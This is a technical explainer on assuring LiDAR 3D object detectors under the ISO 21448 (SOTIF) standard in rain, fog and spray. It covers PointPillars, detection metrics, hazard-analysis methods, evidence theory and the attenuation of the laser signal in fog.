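# Assuring LiDAR 3D object detection in bad weather under SOTIF: simulated data and real-world tests

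## What SOTIF asks of a LiDAR detector trained on data

An automated vehicle plans its path around the cars, cyclists and pedestrians that its sensors detect. One of those sensors is often a LiDAR (light detection and ranging), which measures distances with laser pulses and records each sweep of its surroundings as a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. A neural network called the detector turns the point cloud into boxes, one for each object. Rain, fog, snow and spray disturb the laser measurement, so a detector that works well in clear air can miss objects or detect ones that are not there.

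ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) for road vehicles, defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). These insufficiencies are gaps in what engineers specified or limits in what the technology can do.

### A crash with nothing broken

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway in dense fog, and a much slower vehicle is 60 metres ahead. The fog weakens the laser pulses in both directions, so the LiDAR records only a few points on the vehicle's rear. The detector outputs no box for it, the planning software holds the speed, and the car runs into the vehicle. An inspection afterwards finds no faults. The laser emitted its rated power, the processor computed the network correctly, and the brakes would have worked if they had received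 a command.

The older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Typical causes are a broken wire, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the possible injury, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it, and the rating determines how rigorous development must be. As ISO explains in the introduction to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it. The fog crash involved no such departure, so engineers could follow the ISO 26262 procedure flawlessly and still not address it.

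ISO 21448 describes such a case as a chain of causes. Dense fog is the triggering condition, the specific condition of the scenario that starts the chain. It activates a functional insufficiency in one element of the system, here the limited range of the sensor and detector in fog. This causes an output insufficiency, a missing box, which leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, in this case a failure to brake. Harm follows only if there is a slower vehicle ahead and nobody gains control in time. If the detector missed a parked car two lanes away for the same reason, there would be no consequence.

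The two standards overlap more than the example suggests. ISO concedes that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, and it lists weather among the causes of hazardous events that fall under ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series and several other standards. Separate standards cover cyberattacks and eye damage from the LiDAR beam.

The standard also defines *hazard*, *triggering condition* and *functional insufficiency* in terms of *hazardous behaviour*, but does not define *hazardous behaviour* itself. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that any definition built from the other three terms would be circular. This matters for detector testing because fog counts as a triggering condition only once someone has shown that it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. A test of the detector alone cannot show this,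 however many cars the detector misses. Until that is shown, ISO's term for fog is a *potential* triggering condition.

### Four kinds of scenario

The standard sorts every scenario relevant to the function by whether the developers know of it and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Scenario | Example for a LiDAR detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Car ahead at 40 metres in clear air; the detector finds it |
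| 2 | Known, hazardous | Car ahead in fog so dense that tests have shown misses |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A mix of spray, low sun and an unusual trailer that nobody has considered, and that hides the trailer |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An equally unconsidered mix that happens to do no harm |

Development should shrink both area 2 and area 3, but by different means. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise the goals: evaluate the risk in area 2 and bring it to an acceptable level by modifying the function, and bring area 3 to an acceptable level through an adequate verification and validation strategy. They also caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its consequences can be. A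 test campaign that moves fifty rare scenarios from area 3 to area 2 may therefore barely change the risk.

The frequency of a scenario is hard to estimate because weather and traffic are not independent. Suppose there is fog during 1% of driving time and a slow vehicle close ahead during 2% of driving time. Multiplying these gives 0.02% for both together. But if fog slows traffic so that a slow vehicle is close ahead during 10% of foggy driving, the true figure is 0.1%, five times as much. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence if they want to argue that a scenario is low-risk because it is rare.

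### The cycle of activities

Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard set out the work. Clause 5 covers the specification and design. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of SOTIF for AI-based driving, the specification includes the use cases, the driving policy and the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to function. For the car in the example, the ODD would have to specify whether fog is included and, if so, down to what visibility.

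Under Clause 6 the developers look for hazards at the level of the vehicle and fix acceptance criteria, which express how much risk may remain. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace this step through the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake that brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. Another car may hit it from behind, an event neither harmless nor generally controllable, so the behaviour stays in the analysis. The criterion comes from traffic statistics. If all vehicles in a country drive *M* kilometres a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the mean distance between collisions is

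*B* = *M* / *A*,

and the brake must not intervene without cause more often than once in *B* kilometres. Developers can tighten this with a safety factor. The comparison is already strict in one respect, since most needless braking ends without a collision. It is also lenient in another, as Betschinske and colleagues note, because an emergency brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision that the statistics contain.

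Developers first examine the detector in Clause 7, where they search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, and compare the risk with the criteria from Clause 6. If the risk is too high, Clause 8 describes several kinds of remedy. For the fog case, they could add a radar, cap the speed when visibility drops, take fog out of the ODD, or hand control back to a driver. Each remedy changes the specification, so the developers then return to Clause 5.

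Once the analysis supports going ahead, Clause 9 calls for a verification and validation strategy with validation targets, which are values used to argue that the acceptance criteria are met. Clause 10 covers known scenarios and includes separate verification of the sensing. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, with methods that include long drives on public roads and systematic or random variation of scenario parameters. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating residual risk. Clause 12 gathers the results into an argument and a recommendation for or against release. Clause 13 covers monitoring after release, since fleets in use may reveal triggering conditions that no test contained. These findings feed back into the analysis.

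The emergency-brake example also shows roughly how much driving is needed to test unknown scenarios. It models needless braking as a Poisson process, in which events are independent and their expected number is proportional to the distance driven. A system exactly at the limit of one event per *B* kilometres would then complete τ kilometres without an event with probability exp(−τ/*B*). For 95% confidence that the system is better than the limit, it has to drive about three times *B* kilometres without an event. The model fits less well in bad weather, because a weakness that fog exposes tends to recur for as long as the fog lasts, and kilometres driven in sunshine give little information about it.

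For higher levels of automation, the same derivation gives distances too long to drive, which is a large part of why simulation is appealing. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the methods proposed for reducing the driving effort. They found several promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could entirely replace driving on real roads.

All of this refers to the first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The full text runs to 181 pages and costs 227 Swiss francs, but the definitions and the list of clauses are free to read. It replaced a preliminary specification from 2019, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added the clause on the operation phase. ISO marked it for revision on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026. The revision is at an early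 stage, so the 2022 text remains current. The vocabulary part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, also reached a working draft in 2026, and the wording that separates the two standards could still change.

### How a LiDAR measures range and intensity

A common type of LiDAR sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. Light covers the distance twice, so the range is

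*r* = *c* · *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time between pulse and echo. An object 60 metres away returns its echo after 0.4 microseconds. From the range and the direction of the beam the sensor computes a point with coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*. Many automotive sensors stack several dozen lasers at different vertical angles and spin them, or steer the beams by other means, about ten times a second. One such sweep is a frame.

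The sensor also records each point's intensity, which is the strength of the echo. A number plate or road sign reflects much of the light straight back, while black paint returns little. Intensity also falls when the surface is farther away or more slanted to the beam, and when anything in the air scatters or absorbs the light (covered in the section on weather). If the echo is too weak to stand out from the noise, the sensor records no point.

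Even in clear air, a LiDAR records fewer points on distant objects because its beams spread apart. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 250 of them hit the rear of a car 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at 20 metres, but fewer than 30 hit it at 60 metres. Fog then removes some of the few points on a distant object.

### One frame through PointPillars

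PointPillars (Lang et al., 2019) is a fast detector with a fairly simple structure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses this detector for its tests on real recordings.

The network takes in the frame as a list of points, each with *x*, *y*, *z* and intensity. It divides the ground into a grid, with cells 16 centimetres wide in the original settings, and groups the points above each cell into a pillar. About 97% of the cells contain no points, and the network skips them. It adds five numbers to the four for each remaining point: the point's offset from the average position of the points in its pillar, in three directions, and its offset from the centre of the pillar, in two. A small trained layer converts these nine numbers into 64, and the network keeps the largest value of each across all the points in the pillar.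 Every non-empty pillar therefore becomes a single row of 64 numbers, however many points it contains.

Next, the network puts these rows back at their places in the grid. The result is a feature map, which is like an image of the ground from above with 64 channels instead of three colours. Because the map is flat, the network can process it with the two-dimensional convolutions used in image recognition, which graphics processors compute quickly. The convolutions combine each cell with its neighbours at several scales, so pillars at opposite ends of a car can influence the same output.

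At each position of the resulting map the last layers start from template boxes with the dimensions of a typical car, in two orientations. For every template they compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 and corrections to the position, size and heading. Each box then consists of the values that Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, write as

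*B* = [*x*, *y*, *z*, *l*, *w*, *h*, *θ*, class],

the centre, the length, width and height, the rotation about the vertical axis, and the kind of object. The software discards boxes with scores below a threshold. Several boxes usually remain on the same car, so a final step removes the duplicates: it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes those that overlap it by more than a set amount, and goes on to the next highest. Whatever survives goes to the planner.

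In the fog example, the slower vehicle might contribute four points in two or three pillars. The score of the best box there drops below the threshold, and the detector discards the box. PointPillars gives no warning when this happens, because the later layers receive the same input for an empty cell whether the road is clear or no light returned.

Other detectors differ from PointPillars mainly in how they represent the points. Voxel-based networks also divide the space by height, into small boxes called voxels, which keeps more of the vertical shape but requires more computation. Point-based networks work on the individual points and their neighbours without a grid. PointPillars is a single-stage detector, which goes directly from the feature map to the final boxes, whereas a two-stage detector first proposes regions and then refines each with an additional network. Patel and Jung, drawing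 on a survey by Fernandes and colleagues, describe two-stage detectors as typically more accurate and slower. Changing the point representation or the number of stages does not recover points that the sensor did not record.

### Correct, false and missed detections

Judging a detector's boxes requires ground truth, the boxes taken as correct. Human annotators draw them in recorded data, and the simulator exports them in simulated data. ISO notes that a complete and objective scene can exist only in simulation, because on a real road the only information available is a sensor's incomplete and possibly wrong projection of the scene. Annotators labelling a foggy frame lack the same points as the detector.

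The usual measure of agreement between a predicted and a true box is the intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose the true box around a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box, of the same size and at the same height, is half a metre too far forward and half a metre to the side. Seen from above, the boxes share 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25 square metres and together cover 10.75, so the IoU is 0.49. At the common threshold of 0.5 this detection counts as wrong, although a driver would say the system had found the car.

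In their 2026 paper Patel and Jung pair each annotated car with at most one detection, and count a detection as correct if it has such a partner and the two boxes reach an IoU of 0.5 or more. Everything else is a false detection, and the category is mixed. It includes a box on empty road, a badly placed box on a real car, a second box on a car that already has one, and a box on an object the annotators left out. An annotated object without a matching box is a missed detection. Two ratios follow:

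precision = correct detections / all detections,

recall = correct detections / all annotated objects.

If a frame contains ten cars and the detector outputs eight boxes, six of them correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. Raising the confidence threshold tends to improve precision but never raises recall. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number by averaging precision over the levels of recall reached as the threshold falls.

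Under SOTIF, the two errors lead to different hazards. A false detection can make the vehicle brake or swerve unnecessarily, as in the emergency-brake example, while a missed detection can keep it from braking when it should. The ratios don't account for the vehicle's speed or the error's location, so missing a car directly ahead lowers recall as much as missing one at the edge of the sensor's range.

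### A specification made of examples

ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the *specified* functionality. At the vehicle level, engineers can specify that the car shall brake for a slower vehicle in its lane, but they cannot specify which arrangements of points are a vehicle. A set of training frames with annotated boxes takes the place of that specification, and training adjusts millions of weights until the network's output fits the boxes. Nothing defines what the network should do with four points in fog unless the set happens to include frames of that kind.

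This blurs a distinction the standard relies on. ISO's example of an insufficiency of specification is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified the sign. Its example of a performance insufficiency is an emergency brake whose algorithm mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. If a detector trained only on clear-weather data misses a car in fog, the failure fits both descriptions. The label matters because the remedies differ. A gap in the specification calls for more foggy training data or a narrower ODD, but if the information never reached the network, the remedy may be a different sensor.

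The search under Clause 7 is also harder. Physics gives some guidance on when the sensor's echo becomes too weak, but there is no comparable derivation for the network, and engineers cannot tell from its weights that it fails on wet trailers. Retraining on fog data as a remedy also changes weights that the network uses in clear air, so scenarios that had moved to area 1 need testing again.

ISO names machine learning in the standard's introduction as a technology to which these insufficiencies are especially relevant, and includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the scope. The contents list of the preceding draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), shows about six pages on machine learning, in an annex that offers guidance but imposes no requirements. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles.

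The developers of a detector can state a statistical performance target, such as a maximum share of wrong detections. Patel and Jung observe that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" for elements of the system without defining it. They also stress that a statistical guarantee obtained on recorded data holds only for data with the same distribution, including the same mix of distances, weather and places. Meeting the target on dry roads therefore does not show that a detector meets it in other conditions, and the developers still have to find out which of those conditions to measure.

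## Finding the conditions that can make the detector fail

Engineers usually find these conditions by working backwards from dangerous vehicle behaviour. They describe what the vehicle should do and where, decide which behaviour would be dangerous there, and trace that behaviour back to an error in the detector's output. They then look for weather, objects or road layouts that could cause the error. If they started from a list of bad weather, they would find many conditions that disturb the point cloud without changing how the vehicle behaves.

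### Overtaking a cyclist in rain and fog

Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, work through one such case. A car with a LiDAR drives at 60 km/h in rain and patches of fog, on a two-lane country road without a cycle lane. Ahead of it, a cyclist rides at 20 km/h on the right side of the road, and a truck approaches in the other lane at 70 km/h. The car is supposed to detect both, then move briefly into the oncoming lane to pass the cyclist. The ODD entries are a straight, narrow asphalt road in daylight, with rain, fog and cyclists.

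The speeds determine how far away the detector must find the truck. Suppose the car pulls out 20 metres behind the cyclist and returns to its lane 20 metres ahead. Gaining those 40 metres at a relative speed of 40 km/h takes 3.6 seconds, and in that time the gap to the truck shrinks by 130 metres. The detector therefore has to find the truck at well over 130 metres. With the beam spacing assumed earlier, 0.2 by 0.4 degrees, the front of a truck 2.5 metres wide and 3.5 metres high returns only about 20 points at 130 metres, even in clear air.

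Patel and Jung name two triggering conditions: fog that causes noise in the point cloud, and a wet road that lengthens the braking distance. The insufficiencies are a sensor that performs worse in rain and fog, and a deep-learning model with too little training data for such weather. The potential hazardous behaviours they list are a wrong estimate of the cyclist's position, which could lead to a collision, and an inaccurate perception of the truck, which could lead to a head-on collision.

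This chain needs some correction before anyone can test it. A wrong position is an error in the detector's output, and the vehicle's behaviour comes one step later. The wet road, as the chain describes it, affects braking and not the detector, so it changes how far away the car must detect the cyclist. If the car starts braking after one second and slows to the cyclist's speed at 7 m/s² on dry asphalt, a detection at 20 metres is just early enough. At 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs about 27 metres. The table below adds the missing steps.

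| Behaviour of the car | Error in the boxes | Insufficiency | Potential triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 60 km/h behind the cyclist | Cyclist missed | Too few points on a narrow object; hardly any cyclists in fog in the training data | Fog patch between car and cyclist |
| Passes too close to the cyclist | Box too far to the right | Poor position estimate from an incomplete outline | Heavy rain |
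| Pulls out in front of the truck | Truck missed, or box too far away | Range shorter than overtaking requires | Fog or heavy rain |
| Brakes hard with traffic behind | False box in the lane | Network outputs a box for echoes from droplets | Edge of a fog patch; spray |

Patel and Jung don't list the needless braking in the last row as a hazard, although they include false detections among the possible outcomes later in the analysis.

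ISO 26262 ratings can't be used to shorten such a table. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module rated QM, meaning that ordinary quality management suffices, can still contribute to a SOTIF hazard.

Some insufficiencies also lie outside the detector. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that cannot predict what a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle will do, because its specification omits hidden areas that may contain pedestrians. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area, and the remedy is to add hidden areas to the specification and define how the vehicle should behave near them. A fog patch could also count as a hidden area. If the specification treats the road behind the patch as free, the planner may not make the vehicle wait, and a better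 detector would solve only part of the problem.

### Cause trees, control loops and guidewords

The right-hand column of the table is the hardest to fill. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a dissertation written in collaboration with Volkswagen, compares the common methods by whether they help experts discover triggering conditions or only organise known ones.

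A cause tree starts from the hazard and branches down into its causes, with AND where several have to coincide and OR where one is enough. For the head-on collision, an engineer might write that the car pulls out if the truck is close AND the LiDAR detector misses it AND no other sensor detects it. From the finished tree, engineers can calculate the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that suffice for the hazard, and see where an additional radar would break a combination. But the tree includes spray only if somebody has already thought of it. Zhu comes to the same conclusion about inductive worksheets, in which engineers go through the system element by element and record each insufficiency with its trigger and consequence. Both methods make it easy to trace known conditions but give no guidance on finding new ones.

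System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. Engineers draw the control loop, which here consists of the planner, the steering and brakes, the moving car, and the sensor and detector that inform the planner. They then consider how each command could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, given when dangerous, badly timed, or of the wrong duration. The command to move into the oncoming lane, for example, is unsafe while the truck is too close. The engineers then look for reasons the planner would issue it anyway. The detector may have missed the truck, the truck's box may have arrived late, or the planner may treat any lane without boxes as free. An analysis that began with missed detections could easily overlook the delay and the planner's assumption.

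ISO 21448 recommends STPA for identifying triggering conditions, but Zhu finds that it gives too little guidance on how finely to model the system and its surroundings, and on how to get from an unsafe command to concrete scenarios. A car can fail to slow down in countless scenarios, so experts brainstorm a few, which tend to resemble each other. Researchers have adapted STPA to learned components, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) includes one STPA-based approach for deriving the safety requirements of machine-learned perception. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that existing studies focus on individual modules of conventional systems and do not comprehensively cover end-to-end driving networks. This gap matters less for a separate LiDAR detector.

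Zhu's own method combines guidewords with a grid. Experts divide a recorded scenario into phases and apply words such as "too late", "too little" or "falsified" to each intended manoeuvre. In one example, a car should keep its speed as it passes a cyclist who has stopped at the edge of the lane. Applying "falsified" gives an unintended halt, which is dangerous because of the traffic behind. The experts then consider whether each element of the scene could cause that halt at any stage of processing, from sensor reception to action. One condition they found was a cyclist touching a bike rack, because the software might fail to separate the two. In four workshops, 16 developers and test engineers worked mainly from ten urban scenarios and produced 122 conditions.

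The list is long, but its length doesn't prove that the method beats STPA. Zhu designed the method and supports the comparison with arguments rather than a trial in which similar experts used each method on the same scenarios. She acknowledges that nobody can prove such a list complete and that it depends on the experts' judgement. The weather entries are also among the vaguest. "Rain heavy", "rain light" and "fog" have no units, and the only insufficiency listed beside them is "sensor performance".

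Simulation can test such candidates against an explicit criterion. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) classifies a generated scenario as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint at any moment of the run, and as known and safe otherwise. One run without a violation is weak evidence that a scenario is safe. The criterion also applies to the whole scenario, so someone still has to work out which part caused the failure. Because the framework describes the scene with discrete symbolic positions, it is better suited to finding dangerous arrangements of traffic than to showing how fog affects a point cloud.

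### Estimating the influence of conditions from recorded drives

Expert lists do not show how strongly a condition affects the detector. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, estimate this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and every variable has a table of probabilities given its causes. Two LiDAR experts supplied the diagram. Weather influences the road surface and the illumination, and these influence reflection. Reflection, occlusion and truncation (an object only partly in view) then influence whether the detector misses an object. The probabilities come from counting:

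*P*(missed | conditions) = missed objects under these conditions / all objects under these conditions.

A car with four LiDARs on its roof recorded the data, mostly on highways near Stuttgart. Adee and colleagues divided the car's surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and learned a separate set of tables for each cell, which gave them a map of miss rates. The detector missed fewer objects close to the car and more when they were largely occluded.

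When Adee and colleagues used the network to predict misses from single variables such as weather or occlusion, the predictions were right in 72% to 76% of cases. Whether that is good depends on how many objects the detector missed. If it missed a quarter of them, always predicting a detection would be right 75% of the time. They also warn that the accuracy can look too high when training and test data come from the same places and drives, and that probabilities for rare states are unreliable. Their example of a rare state is tunnel lighting, but dense fog has the same problem.

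The experts may also have left a cause out of the diagram. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) search for such omissions in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. They learn the tables from 80% of the data and search the remaining 20% for surprises, such as a miss where the network assigned a miss a low probability. Each outcome's p-value is roughly the share of training outcomes that were at least as improbable. Experts inspect a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes are significant at the 5% level.

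On average, about 3.7% of the test scenes qualified, few enough to examine by hand. In the analysis of missed objects, the experts suggested a new cause for 33 scenes and found none for another 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each, and suspected an error in the ground truth in eight cases. They accepted traffic density as an addition to the diagram, which reduced the number of surprising scenes by about 25% for misses and about 50% for occlusion. They rejected vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving), which increased the number by 29%. They left the difference between highway and urban driving undecided because only 863 of some 200,500 data points were urban.

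This method can find causes that the experts had not listed, if those causes occur in the recordings and someone recognises them. Weather was already in the diagram, but none of the ten new candidates was a more specific weather effect such as spray. The recordings may have contained too few such effects. Adee and colleagues add that even an accepted cause may be a proxy for a third variable that nobody has labelled.

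### Combining conflicting evidence

For a cyclist in a fog patch there may be almost nothing to count. Patel and Jung use Dempster-Shafer theory for this situation because it needs no prior probabilities and can represent ignorance separately. Ordinary probability divides everything between "missed" and "detected". In Dempster-Shafer theory, an analyst can also assign weight to "one or the other", which means that the evidence does not decide. The term for these weights is mass, and the masses from one source of evidence add up to 1. Two quantities follow for any set of outcomes *A*:

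belief(*A*) = sum of the masses of all sets contained in *A*,

plausibility(*A*) = sum of the masses of all sets that overlap *A*.

Belief is thus a lower bound on the probability and plausibility an upper bound. Here is an example with invented masses:

| Evidence | Cyclist missed | Cyclist detected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog density | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rain intensity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

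The fog evidence alone gives a miss a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. To combine the rows, the analyst multiplies each mass in the fog row by each mass in the rain row and assigns the product to whatever the two entries have in common. "Missed" receives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. "Detected" receives 0.23 in the same way, and "undecided" receives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The remaining 0.32 comes from contradictory pairs, such as "missed" in the fog row and "detected" in the rain row.

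Dempster's original rule discards this conflict and scales up the rest, which puts the probability of a miss between 0.53 and 0.66. Yager's rule adds the conflict to "undecided", which raises its mass to 0.41 and widens the interval to between 0.36 and 0.77. Patel and Jung chose Yager's rule because their sources of evidence conflict strongly.

Patel and Jung apply evidence theory to four outcomes: cyclist detected, truck detected, object missed, and false detection. The theory requires outcomes that exclude one another, yet a detector can find the cyclist and miss the truck in the same frame. The outcomes also omit a cyclist detected in the wrong place, which is the first hazard in their chain. The analysis may also count evidence twice. The combination rules assume independent sources, but in their diagram rain affects road wetness, which affects sensor performance, and all three enter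 the analysis. They make the masses conditional on these dependencies, which addresses the problem in principle.

### What the ranking can support

Patel and Jung rank the sources of uncertainty in two ways. The first ranking uses the gap between plausibility and belief. Rain intensity, sensor performance and surface type have a high impact, with gaps of at least 0.5. Wet roads, noise, the quality of the model's training and the distance of the object have a moderate impact. Fog density, scattering of the laser signal and variation in reflection have a low one, with gaps below 0.2. The second ranking uses how much belief and plausibility vary between conditions. Scattering and rain intensity rank highest, followed by wet roads and sensor performance.

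So scattering is in the lowest group of one ranking and at the top of the other. Both can be true because the interval can be narrow at every level of scattering and still shift a long way from one level to the next. But in their conclusion, Patel and Jung cite the variance analysis for the leading group of the gap ranking.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures how undecided the evidence is. If the evidence clearly showed that dense fog causes misses, both values would be high and the gap would be small, so fog would be labelled "low impact". A tester who read "low impact" as "harmless" would drop fog from the plan, although fog is one of the triggering conditions. The limits of 0.2 and 0.5 are quartiles of the same set of gaps, so some sources will end up in the top group however small the gaps are.

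The value of either ranking depends on the masses. Patel and Jung state that they derived the masses from simulation data, but they also list subjectivity in assigning them as a limitation. They plot the masses without explaining how many simulated frames each one represents or how they converted detection results into masses. The rankings can help testers decide what to vary first, but they cannot provide the probability that a detector misses a cyclist in the rain, which is needed to compare the risk with an acceptance criterion.

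### Insufficiencies of learned detectors

One entry in the cyclist example, the lack of training data for rain and fog, would not exist for a detector with hand-written rules. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch compiled an early list of such weaknesses in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), aiming to replace general worries about black boxes with specific technical concerns. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) extended the work to fourteen concerns in four categories: the open world in which the vehicle drives, data preparation, the characteristics of the networks, and their evaluation within the ODD. The following concerns matter most for a LiDAR detector in bad weather.

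Training sets contain few examples of objects in rare weather. Suppose a set has 20,000 frames, with fog in 1% of them and cyclists in 5%. If the two are independent, only about ten frames show a cyclist in fog, and these may all come from one drive. Collecting more data in proportion to normal traffic makes the set larger but hardly changes the share of frames that show cyclists in fog.

Networks can also be overconfident. When confidence scores are reliable, about nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 are correct. A network trained in clear weather may not be this reliable in fog, where it may give a high score to a cluster of droplets. Comparing several separately trained networks can expose some of these cases, as a later section describes.

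The detector's intended behaviour may also be unspecified. In five of the scenes that Adee and colleagues examined, the suspected cause was cars loaded on a trailer. The detector could output a box for each car or one for the whole vehicle. Unless the annotation rules specify which is correct, annotators may label such scenes differently, and a test cannot distinguish a detection error from a disagreement about the rules.

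Finally, the evaluation can hide a weakness. If neighbouring frames from the same foggy drive appear in both the training and test sets, the detector may do well on those test frames but fail on another foggy drive.

If a detector misses its performance target in a certain condition, its supplier can set a separate confidence threshold for that condition. Patel and Jung (2026) explain that the vehicle then needs a run-time signal to trigger the switch. Without one, the supplier has to find a single threshold that works across several conditions, or the manufacturer has to fall back on remedies such as a narrower ODD. A condition that the vehicle can measure while driving is therefore more useful than one that only an analyst can recognise afterwards.

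### Conditions with measurable levels

A tester needs to specify rain and fog as quantities with units, so that a simulated run and a run on a test track can refer to the same condition. Labels such as "heavy rain" are not precise enough. Patel and Jung grade rain and fog as low, medium or high, and Zhu's catalogue distinguishes only light from heavy. For fog, the usual quantity is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the standard measure of visibility, in metres. The levels below are illustrative starting values for the cyclist example and do not come from a standard.

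| Condition | Quantity | Levels | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Intensity in mm/h | 0, 2, 10, 30 | Truck missed at long range; false boxes near the car |
| Fog | MOR in m | Over 1,000; 200; 100; 50 | Cyclist or truck missed |
| Fog patch | Length in m, at a fixed MOR | 20, 50, 150 | Box that disappears for several frames |
| Wet road | Depth of water film in mm | 0, 0.5, 1 | Boxes missing or misplaced |
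| Spray from the truck | Distance to the truck in m, at 70 km/h and a fixed film depth | 10, 30, 60 | False box in either lane |
| Cyclist's position | Distance in m | 10, 20, 30, 60 | Cyclist missed or too far to one side |
| Truck's position | Distance in m | 50, 100, 150, 200 | Truck missed or placed too far away |
| Cyclist's clothing | Reflectivity at the laser's wavelength in % | 10, 50, 80 | Cyclist missed |

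Fog patches have their own row because their effect depends on time. At 60 km/h, the car crosses a 50-metre patch in three seconds, or 30 frames at ten frames per second. Patel and Jung acknowledge that their analysis is static, so it cannot show whether a box that disappears at the edge of the patch returns soon enough.

Combining every level of rain, fog, water film, cyclist distance and clothing would give 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 576 cases for the cyclist alone. Some rarely occur, such as prolonged heavy rain on a dry road. A tester can first vary one condition at a time, then combine those that occur together on real roads and affect the same detection, such as rain with a wet road, or fog with dark clothing.

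## What rain, fog, snow, spray and daylight do to LiDAR

Weather can weaken the echo of a laser pulse, add a stronger echo from the air, or change the surface that reflects the pulse. Visibility in fog gives a fair estimate of how much signal the air removes, but the measured intensity of rain or snow gives a poorer one.

### The strength of an echo

Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, start from the power that the sensor receives from a surface at range *R*. In uniform air it is

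*P*(*R*) = *K* · *β* · exp(−2*αR*) / *R*².

*K* combines the sensor's pulse energy, receiver area and optical efficiency. *β* is the reflectivity of the surface in the direction of the sensor. The division by *R*² applies even in clear air, so an object twice as far away returns a quarter of the power. The exponential is the loss in the air, and the extinction coefficient *α* measures how strongly each metre of air scatters or absorbs the light. The exponent contains a 2 because the pulse travels to the object and back.

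Visibility determines *α*. The World Meteorological Organization defines the MOR as the distance over which a parallel beam from an incandescent lamp falls to 5% of its original strength, as Smith, Dudley and colleagues explain in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera* (2026). Setting exp(−*α* · MOR) equal to 0.05 gives

*α* = −ln(0.05) / MOR ≈ 3.0 / MOR,

the same conversion as in *Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations* by Teufel, Volk and colleagues. At an MOR of 50 metres, *α* is 0.06 per metre, and an object 50 metres away returns exp(−2 × 0.06 × 50) = 0.0025, or 0.25%, of its clear-air signal. At an MOR of 200 metres, it returns 22%. The table applies the formula to the fog levels in the test plan, with the cyclist and the truck at the distances from the overtaking example.

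| MOR | Cyclist at 20 m | Car at 50 m | Truck at 130 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 89% | 74% | 46% |
| 200 m | 55% | 22% | 2% |
| 100 m | 30% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 50 m | 9% | 0.25% | below 0.0001% |

Whether the sensor still detects the object depends on how much signal it had to spare. Suppose it can just detect a certain surface at the distance *R*max in clear air. If its detection threshold stays the same, it loses that surface at a shorter range *R* once the visibility falls below

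MOR = 3.0 · *R* / ln(*R*max / *R*).

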